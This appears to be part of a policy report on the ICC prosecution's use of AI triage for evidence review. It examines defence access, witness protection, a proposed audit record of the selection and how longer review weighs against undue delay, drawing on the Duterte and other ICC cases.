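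Chung Chang-ho, a former ICC judge, proposed in 2024 that the whole Court, not just the OTP, should help develop AI, because of the risk of bias. According to Kyunghyang Shinmun, he also thought AI could help judges establish facts from large volumes of evidence, but wanted legal judgment left to judges and lawyers. Involving the whole Court could bring in defence concerns before the tools are finished. But judges who helped design a tool might later have to rule on whether it was fair, so the Registry and defence lawyers would be better placed to take part.

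The best evidence of what sitting judges think comes from McDermott, Hausknecht and Liefgreen's *New evidence, new challenges* (2026). Between October 2022 and March 2025, they interviewed 12 ICC judges, one recently retired, about deepfakes and material recorded on personal devices. The interviewers did not ask about AI triage, but some of the judges' answers are relevant to it.

One judge imagined an organisation that collects 15,000 videos and forwards 1,000 to the Prosecutor, after which the defence asks to see the others. The Prosecutor wouldn't have them, so someone would have to ask the organisation. Selection can begin before evidence reaches the Court, and even a perfect search of the OTP's files would not reveal what was left out. The same judge expected the defence to reply that "we don't have the resources to plough through all these videos". Two other judges thought this type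 of evidence could help the defence prove innocence.

Several judges relied on the parties to choose their evidence sensibly and challenge what the other side submits. One saw no reason to demand technical proof that a video was authentic if nobody disputed it. Only one of the 12 wanted new rules on admissibility. Relying on the parties is sensible for evidence in front of the court, because the other side can see it and object. But if the software left videos in storage, judges would have to ask about the selection themselves, even if nobody had complained.

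### Objections to wider access

Witness protection is the most serious objection. A video sent through OTPLink may show the sender's house or record a neighbour's voice, and a leak could get someone killed. The Icelandic and German cases involved bank customers and private phone calls, so the courts there were protecting privacy more than lives. Removing every identifying detail from 4.3 million items by hand would take more work than reading them, and software would miss some.

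A search run by someone else avoids much of this work, because staff need to check only the results. If a defence search returned 500 files and each took two minutes to check, staff would need about 17 hours. They could withhold or redact the dangerous files and tell the defence how many they had withheld. A judge could settle any dispute.

It matters who runs the defence's searches. Rook's lawyer had to tell the police what he was looking for, which may have given away part of his strategy. A prosecution platform that logs every query would also show the prosecution what the defence is looking for. The Registry could run the searches and keep the queries from the prosecution, but its staff would need access to very sensitive files and enough training to recognise a risk to a witness.

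The Prosecutor obtains some material under a promise of confidentiality, as in Lubanga, and a defence search can't simply override that promise. If the supplier's terms allow it, the search could still cover those files, with any matches going to the judges first. If the terms don't allow this, the defence should at least learn how many files its search excluded.

Most of what the defence needs isn't a supplier's trade secret, since the OTP writes its own search terms and chooses its own cut-offs. If suppliers object that disclosing how their software works would reveal trade secrets, an expert could submit test recordings and count what the software finds without seeing the code. Before signing a contract, the OTP could require the supplier to permit such tests. The OTP may also claim that the Court's rules protect its criteria as internal work, though it would have a better argument for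 protecting a memo on trial strategy than a list of search terms.

Access is also of little use to a defence team that can't afford to use it. In *Digital evidence and fair trial rights at the International Criminal Court*, de Arcos Tejerizo (2023) warns that the expertise needed to analyse digital material may widen the gap between prosecution and defence. Evidence from ordinary criminal cases in the United States is similar. For *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?*, Cheong, Liu and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 people with experience of public defence, the service for defendants who can't pay a lawyer. The interviewees thought AI could help most with reviewing large volumes of evidence, but 59% had never used it professionally. Cost, office rules, confidentiality and poor tools held them back.

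One of those lawyers wanted a "closed universe", meaning a tool that would not pass client information to outsiders. An ICC defence team would need the same. It could share the prosecution's platform cheaply, provided the two sides' work was strictly separated. A separate system would be safer but would need its own licences, storage and specialists. In *Rook*, the presiding judge offered court staff to help go through the data, but the defence made little use of the offer. Defence teams might be more willing to use Registry specialists who worked for them in confidence, particularly if those specialists could also translate.

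### A usable record of the selection

The defence and the judges need a short record that lets them see where the review might have left out evidence. A statement that staff "used AI to assist review" doesn't give them enough to assess the selection. The table shows what such a record might contain, using the invented figures from the earlier illustrations and further invented figures for changed labels and files added by hand.

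| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Tool and version | Name, version and dates of use, and whether it learns from staff decisions |
| Material covered | 4.3 million items, of which the software could not process 86,000 |
| Earlier selection | Which suppliers sent everything they had, and which sent only part |
| Languages | Error rate for each language, with a warning that text searches of Acholi recordings are unreliable |
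| Criteria | Full instructions, search terms or labelled examples, including those for exonerating evidence |
| Cut-off | The 300,000 highest-ranked items, with the name of the person who chose the limit and the reason |
| Test results | Recall of about 94% overall (between 87% and 98%), but 40% in poorly supported languages |
| Overrides | Reviewers rejected 180,000 selected items, changed 9,000 labels and added 1,200 files that the software had left out |
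| Later searches | Date and reason for each, such as a new charge or notice of an alibi |

A defence lawyer who read this record would know that a text search for the wedding was nearly useless if the guests spoke Acholi, and could ask for someone to listen to recordings from that town. If the criteria covered threats, weapons and orders but nothing that might clear a suspect, the lawyer could object to that too. The lawyer could not have found either problem from the overall recall figure alone.

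The test results should be broken down by type of speaker or image as well as by language. McIntyre and Vialle cite studies in which face recognition misclassified darker-skinned women up to 35% of the time and Google's speech recognition was 70% more likely to recognise men's speech accurately than women's. These figures are from 2023 or earlier and may not apply to the OTP's tools. But without a test, neither the defence nor the OTP can know whether those tools are worse at finding evidence from women.

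Keeping such a record is technically feasible even for very large collections. Hansken, the Dutch government's forensic platform, handles cases with more than 700 terabytes of data, about twelve times the 57 terabytes reported for the OTP. According to van Beek's slides, *AI assisted investigations using Hansken* (2023), the platform logs how its software processes data, makes all handling of the results auditable and supports the protection of privileged communications. The slides list "advocacy" and judges among possible users, but under a heading marked for law enforcement only, so they are poor evidence that Dutch defence lawyers can search the platform themselves.

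Van Beek also distinguishes between using software to investigate and using it to produce evidence. He wants algorithms used for evidence to be explainable, validated and repeatable, but would allow AI in investigations with a disclaimer and training for users. This makes sense when investigators then check what the AI found. However, an item that the AI leaves out may never get past the investigative stage. The stricter requirements for testing and repeatability should therefore also apply to triage that excludes items from human review.

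A defence expert could first examine the record and repeat some searches to see whether they give the reported results. If the two sides disagreed, the judges could order them to instruct an expert jointly, or could appoint one themselves, under Regulation 44 of the Regulations of the Court. A joint expert would cost less than two competing ones and could see sensitive files that the defence could not. The expert would still need the defence's help in choosing what to test, because a check of the general recall figure might not include any of the recordings that matter to the accused.

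The judges would mainly need the record, the expert's findings and the power to order another search. They should get the record when the prosecution begins disclosure, while there is still time to act on it. McDermott and colleagues point out that ICC judges often leave admissibility until the end of the trial. That delay can be tolerable for a disputed video that everyone has seen, but it may leave too little time to find witnesses who could confirm an alibi in a video nobody had opened.

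## How does longer review weigh against a trial without undue delay?

Longer review delays a trial only when the rest of the case is ready before the review is finished. That may be uncommon at the ICC, because arrests, medical assessments, translation and witness protection take months, and reviewers can keep reading during that time. Twenty reviewers would take about 2.2 years to look once at everything in the OTP's review system, but would have taken about five weeks to look once at what the Office had collected in the Duterte case by the spring of 2025. The bigger threat to a timely trial is probably that an important item is found after witnesses have testified.

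### What counts as undue delay

Article 67 of the Rome Statute gives an accused person the right to be tried "without undue delay" (67(1)(c)) and to have adequate time to prepare (67(1)(b)). Article 64(2) requires the trial judges to make the trial both fair and expeditious. None of these provisions sets a time limit. The European Court of Human Rights considers how complex a case is, how the accused and the authorities behaved, and what is at stake for the accused. Under that approach, a prosecutor's office could defend months of careful reading in a complex case more easily than months in which nobody was assigned to read.

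The right to a trial without undue delay belongs to someone who faces a charge, so review time before an arrest generally doesn't count. After an arrest, Article 60(4) requires the judges to consider release if "inexcusable delay by the Prosecutor" has kept a suspect in custody for an unreasonable period before trial.

If disclosure runs late, the test depends on what a party wants.

| Situation | What the judges ask |
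|---|---|
| The prosecution wants more time before a deadline | Is there good cause? |
| The prosecution wants more time after the deadline | Did reasons outside its control prevent it from asking earlier? |
| The prosecution wants to use a late incriminating item | Should they allow it onto the list of evidence? |
| The prosecution finds an exonerating item late | Nothing, because it must disclose the item as soon as practicable |
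| The defence wants a postponement | Does it need more time to prepare? |
| The defence wants the case stayed | Has a fair trial become impossible? |

The first test is fairly easy to meet. In the Duterte case, the judges moved a deadline for witness material to 1 July 2025, partly because neither the defence nor the victims' counsel objected, according to Asia News Network's *ICC extends deadline to disclose witnesses, materials vs Philippine ex-president Duterte*. The second test is much harder, because an office that chose its own software, criteria and cut-off would struggle to argue that a missed file was outside its control.

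The prosecution may be unable to use incriminating items at trial if it discloses them late. In the case against Paul Gicheru, a Kenyan lawyer accused of corrupting witnesses, the prosecution disclosed 57 items on 22 December 2021. In its filing, published by the ICC (2021), it accepted that it couldn't rely at trial on incriminating items disclosed after 15 November without the judges' permission. This restriction doesn't apply to exonerating items. The judges' 2025 order in the Duterte case, as quoted in GMA News' *ICC*, covered the exonerating material that the prosecution "has identified thus far", which allows for more to be identified later.

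### Who waits

Duterte spent 628 days in custody between his surrender and the opening of his trial, which AFP's *Duterte pleads not guilty at start of blockbuster ICC trial* (2026) dates to 30 November 2026. He is 81, and a case ends without a verdict if the accused dies. Judges normally deduct time in custody from a sentence, but a suspect who goes free may get no compensation. Maxime Mokom, a militia leader from the Central African Republic, spent about 19 months in ICC custody before the prosecution withdrew the charges. The judges refused him compensation, and the Appeals Chamber confirmed their decision in September 2025, according to the ICC's *Report on the activities of the International Criminal Court* (2025).

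A detained suspect may want the case to move quickly but also want more time. Mokom's lawyers urged the judges to move quickly because he had been in custody for so long, but later asked to postpone his confirmation hearing, where judges decide whether the evidence is strong enough for a trial. The prosecution opposed the postponement in a filing published by the International Criminal Court, arguing that the request failed even the less strict test for granting one.

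Longer review also keeps victims waiting. VERA Files' *Kaufman to ICC* reports that lawyers for Duterte's alleged victims told the judges that families had waited "more than a decade". Over time, witnesses forget, move away or die. An extra year probably does the most harm soon after the events, since a witness describing a killing 18 years ago has already forgotten most of what they will forget. Investigators can limit this harm by interviewing people before reading files. Article 56 of the Statute also allows early testimony if a witness may not be available later, and the OTP is preserving evidence this way for its Georgia cases while suspects remain at large.

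The last group is harder to notice because its members are involved in other cases. Twenty reviewers who spend two years on one evidence set aren't available for any other, so a suspect in a different case may wait longer.

### From hours to months

Twenty people each working 1,600 hours a year provide 32,000 hours, or about 615 a week averaged over the full year, including holidays. The table applies this capacity to four sets at one minute an item.

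| Set | Items | Time for 20 reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in the OTP's review system | 4.3 million | 2.2 years |
| A selected set of 300,000 plus a sample of 3,000 | 303,000 | 8 weeks |
| An equal share for each of twelve situations | 358,000 | 10 weeks |
| Duterte investigation, spring 2025 | 177,593 | 5 weeks |

The last row comes from a prosecution filing reported in *Ex-Pres Duterte's ICC battle heats up ahead of trial*. The Office had 129,358 items in Relativity and was still processing 48,235 in another database. The two databases held 261,543 pages, an average of about one and a half pages per item.

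The 2.2-year figure is therefore a poor guide to how long full review would delay any one suspect's trial, because nobody is tried on the evidence from all twelve situations. But a minute is also very little time for review. Duterte's lawyers allow three minutes a page, and at that speed the same 20 people would need about 21 weeks, plus time for recordings. On these assumptions, full review of his case would have taken between one and five months, which is significant but much shorter than his wait for trial.

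### What else sets the pace

The table gives the dates of stages in three suspects' cases. Ali Muhammad Ali Abd-Al-Rahman led a militia in Darfur, and Khaled El Hishri was a senior official at a prison in Libya.

| Stage | Abd-Al-Rahman | Duterte | El Hishri |
|---|---|---|---|
| First warrant | April 2007 | 7 March 2025 | 10 July 2025 |
| In ICC custody | June 2020 | 12 March 2025 | 1 December 2025 |
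| Confirmation hearing ended | May 2021 | 27 February 2026 | 22 May 2026 |
| Trial opened | April 2022 | 30 November 2026 | – |
| Judgment | 6 October 2025 | Unlikely before 2028 | – |

The ICC's *Decision on the confirmation of charges against Mr Rodrigo Roa Duterte* (2026) gives the Duterte dates up to confirmation. The estimate for his verdict comes from Reuters, as relayed by Infokava's *Duterte trial opens in The Hague*. Parliamentarians for Global Action, a network of legislators, gives the dates of El Hishri's surrender and the end of his hearing.

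It took 13 years to arrest Abd-Al-Rahman, and his judges took almost ten months after the closing statements in December 2024 to reach a judgment. Faster sorting of evidence would have shortened neither period. El Hishri spent about four and a half months in German custody before Germany handed him over. In that time, 20 reviewers could together have spent a minute on each of about 726,000 items without delaying his case.

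Duterte's confirmation hearing moved from September 2025 to February 2026 because his lawyers argued that he was unfit to take part. The prosecution used the delay to disclose 1,242 more items between September and 5 February, many of them potentially exonerating or relevant to the defence's preparation, according to the Daily Tribune (2026).

Interpretation, translation and witness protection also take time. In May 2026 the Registry was still recruiting and training interpreters for Philippine languages, according to The Manila Times' *ICC hears proposed dates for Duterte trial as status conference opens* (2026). The prosecution said it had reviewed 11 key tasks it needed to finish before the trial. In the case against Alfred Yekatom and Patrice-Edouard Ngaïssona from the Central African Republic, a prosecution filing published by the ICC (2020) included the pandemic and the transcription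 and translation of Sango recordings among the preparatory issues. The Duterte prosecutors also asked for four more weeks, until 20 June 2025, to apply to withhold witnesses' identities, according to Asia News Network's *ICC prosecution requests deadline extension for disclosure of witnesses in Duterte case*.

But an office can't count on such gaps. German police arrested El Hishri six days after the judges issued his warrant, and Duterte was in The Hague within five days of his. The OTP has more control over when it requests a warrant than over when the suspect is arrested, so it is safest to review the evidence before making the request.

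Some delay also comes from starting a review late. The Registry held items seized from Duterte at his arrest, and his lawyers argued that prosecutors had known about them since 14 March 2025 (DZRH, *Duterte defense asks ICC to deny prosecution access to seized items*). The prosecution asked to inspect them on 1 May 2026, more than 13 months later, and the judges allowed partial access on 3 July (Divina, 2026, *ICC allows partial access to Duterte-seized materials*). His lawyers said a full review would probably take months, and there was time for that in 2025.

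### Has anyone measured the time saved?

No one appears to have independently measured how much time AI review has saved in a war-crimes case, or whether it brought a trial forward. The boldest claim for criminal work, a cut from weeks to days, comes from Cellebrite, which sells the software. The better measurements come from civil matters. The law students who checked debt-collection files worked about a quarter faster with a language model. The opioid test found a far larger saving, but its two reviews missed different amounts.

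All of these figures measure working hours, but a trial date depends on whichever task finishes last. Duterte waited more than 20 months for his trial. If reading evidence had held up everything else for two of those months, software that halved the reading time would have saved one month, or about 5% of the wait. If reading had held nothing up, the software would not have shortened the wait, though staff could have done other work.

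### How the reading passed to the defence

The prosecution's disclosures to Duterte's lawyers grew very quickly towards the end.

| Date | Items disclosed so far |
|---|---|
| 21 March 2025 | 181 |
| Confirmation stage | 5,275 |
| 31 August 2026 | Over 25,000 |
| 25 September 2026 | 62,130 |

The first figure is from the Manila Bulletin's *ICC prosecutor has 2 witnesses, 8,565-page evidence vs Duterte*. The others come from defence filings reported by Millenas (2026), in *Duterte’s counsel asks ICC to order prosecution to refile charges*, and in *Duterte camp flags 62,000-plus evidence ahead of ICC trial, seeks 10,000 cap* (2026). The defence lawyers counted 320,000 pages and over 1,000 recordings, and estimated that reading the documents once would take 16,000 hours. That is three months of work for 40 people. At 30 seconds a page, seven people could read the documents in the same time,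 so the estimate depends heavily on how closely a lawyer needs to read.

Much of the growth came from one dataset of about 44,400 items on drug-related deaths. According to the Daily Tribune's *Duterte defense asks ICC to trim 62K-item evidence list* (2026), the defence says prosecutors supplied a spreadsheet of 52,103 rows with it, each row containing an evidence number and an AI-generated summary. The defence alleges that prosecutors picked out what they considered incriminating and left the defence to navigate the rest using the spreadsheet. The prosecution denies having simply "dumped" the material and says it separated the incriminating items from those open to inspection under Rule 77.

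This approach uses AI for triage and leaves the rest of the review to the defence. The defence searched the summaries and found descriptions praising the "meticulousness and thoroughness" of police investigations into the deaths, which might help Duterte. The summaries were evidently useful, but searching them can't reveal what they left out. The defence also argues that prosecutors can't class thousands of items as material to defence preparation without first working out whether they are.

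At a later hearing, Duterte's lead counsel, Peter Haynes, said that 8,393 items on the prosecution's evidence list came from a "large data set" of reports on deaths in police operations. If this is the same dataset, about 36,000 items remained. Twenty reviewers could have looked at each item for a minute in about a week. Reviewing them at the defence's pace would have taken 15 weeks if the items were as long as the average in the record.

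Haynes called postponement the normal remedy but instead asked for a new case record of no more than 10,000 items by 7 October. It would contain all the exonerating evidence and properly reviewed incriminating and Rule 77 material, while the rest stayed accessible. The prosecution would have had eight working days to sort 62,130 items, which would have required about 16 people at a minute an item, or 250 at the defence's own reading speed. It would most likely have relied more on software and done less of the proper review that the defence was asking for.

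The prosecution replied that the cap would remove a highly relevant dataset (Millenas, *Prosecution urges ICC to reject Duterte’s lawyer bid to cap evidence*, 2026). On 13 October the presiding judge, Joanna Korner, said the request was "at the moment refused" (Daily Tribune, *ICC junks defense camp's bid to cut by nearly 50% prosecution's evidence*, 2026).

The same judges had already rejected a request to add a field to the evidence listings for recording expert verification of online and user-generated items. They wrote on 28 September that, with so much material, such a duty might be unnecessary and could cause "a needless delay to the start of the trial". *ICC rejects Duterte bid for expert verification of evidence* (2026) also reports that they approved a field for each item's web address instead. An expert report on every UN document would waste time. But if the volume of material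 is a reason not to require checks, a party that discloses more faces less scrutiny per item, and the judges will need some other way to discourage indiscriminate disclosure.

### Three times to do the reading

An office could finish a full review before seeking charges, triage first and widen the review before the disclosure deadline, or keep reviewing throughout the trial.

| Timing | Main cost | If an exonerating item surfaces late |
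|---|---|---|
| Full review before charges | Victims wait, and the suspect stays free | Staff may have seen it without recognising it, so they need to search again |
| Triage, then wider review before the deadline | A few months of intensive work | The prosecution may drop an allegation, or the judges may postpone the trial |
| Review throughout the trial | Repeated interruptions | Witnesses may have to return, and the accused may have spent years in custody |

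Full review before charges protects suspects best when it works, because a video that clears someone may prevent the arrest. It suits an old or small investigation. In a continuing war, it might never end because new files keep arriving, and a suspect who is still committing crimes would remain free in the meantime. It also takes place before anyone has raised an alibi, so a reviewer may watch a wedding video without realizing that it supports one, and the files would have to be searched again later.

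A prosecutor's office that triages its evidence first can seek a warrant on the strongest material and review the rest in the months after an arrest. Duterte's surrender and the first disclosure deadline, 1 July 2025, were 111 days apart. Twenty reviewers had about 9,700 hours in that period, over three times what they needed to look at each item collected by that spring for one minute, but not enough to spend three minutes on each page. If they had found evidence of an alibi in June, his lawyers would have had months to trace anyone who could confirm it. An item found just before trial might delay the start by several weeks, but the judges would not yet have heard a witness.

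The prosecution can't do some of the search until the defence says what it disputes. According to VERA Files' *ICC sets Duterte trial rules, charges to be read Nov. 30*, the judges told Duterte's lawyers to set out the disputed issues and the general nature of their defence by 30 October. That left the prosecution a month to search the evidence again before the trial opening.

Disclosure during trial is already routine. In the case against Mahamat Said, filings published by the International Criminal Court show that the prosecution disclosed its 128th trial package of incriminating material on 22 February 2024 and had reached its 137th by 25 April. These packages could be small; the 137th contained eleven items, including four translations. Continuing to review material during trial is sensible because the case can change at any stage.

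It is the most disruptive of the three if it is the only plan for unread material. Prosecutors expect to call between 70 and 100 witnesses against Duterte. If an alibi video turned up after 50 had testified, the defence might need to question several of them again, because it would have planned its earlier questions without knowing about the video. The 2025 disclosures show a milder form of the same problem. After receiving them, Duterte's lawyers asked to add 78 items to their evidence list. The prosecution had disclosed 24 of these only in November and December. The defence already had the other 54, but said that they had gained "renewed importance" in light of the new material.

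### Does early review shorten later litigation?

The argument for longer review is that the prosecution can fix a problem once, whereas the defence, the victims' lawyers and the judges would each have to deal with it separately. Duterte's lawyers complained that about 17,500 items, more than a quarter of the record, had wrong dates, and that one photograph of a tube light appeared 21 times. Wrong dates make every search by date unreliable. Correcting 17,500 of them at a minute each would take 20 people about half a week.

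The case offers some support for this. Haynes's motion led to a written reply, and problems with the volume of evidence took up much of a hearing in October, seven weeks before the trial. In Lubanga, a dispute over documents that the prosecution could not disclose delayed the opening of the trial by seven months, though nobody had overlooked those documents. The Duterte prosecutors told the judges in May that more time would reduce the risk of errors, but gave no figures.

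On the other hand, Duterte's trial opened on the planned day, just over seven months after the judges confirmed the charges. His lawyers had cited earlier cases in which the gap was 14 to 19 months, according to VERA Files' *Duterte won’t attend first status conference at ICC*. Disorderly disclosure evidently doesn't have to delay a trial. Judges can keep the date and leave the defence less prepared, and the trial would then look efficient on a timeline.

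Early review could also lengthen a case. Reviewers who open more files will find more that the defence is entitled to see, and lawyers need time to read it. How well the reviewers sort what they find probably determines whether this takes more time than the avoided disputes would have. The defence could read a few hundred correctly dated items, each with the reason for its disclosure, far faster than another spreadsheet of 50,000 rows.
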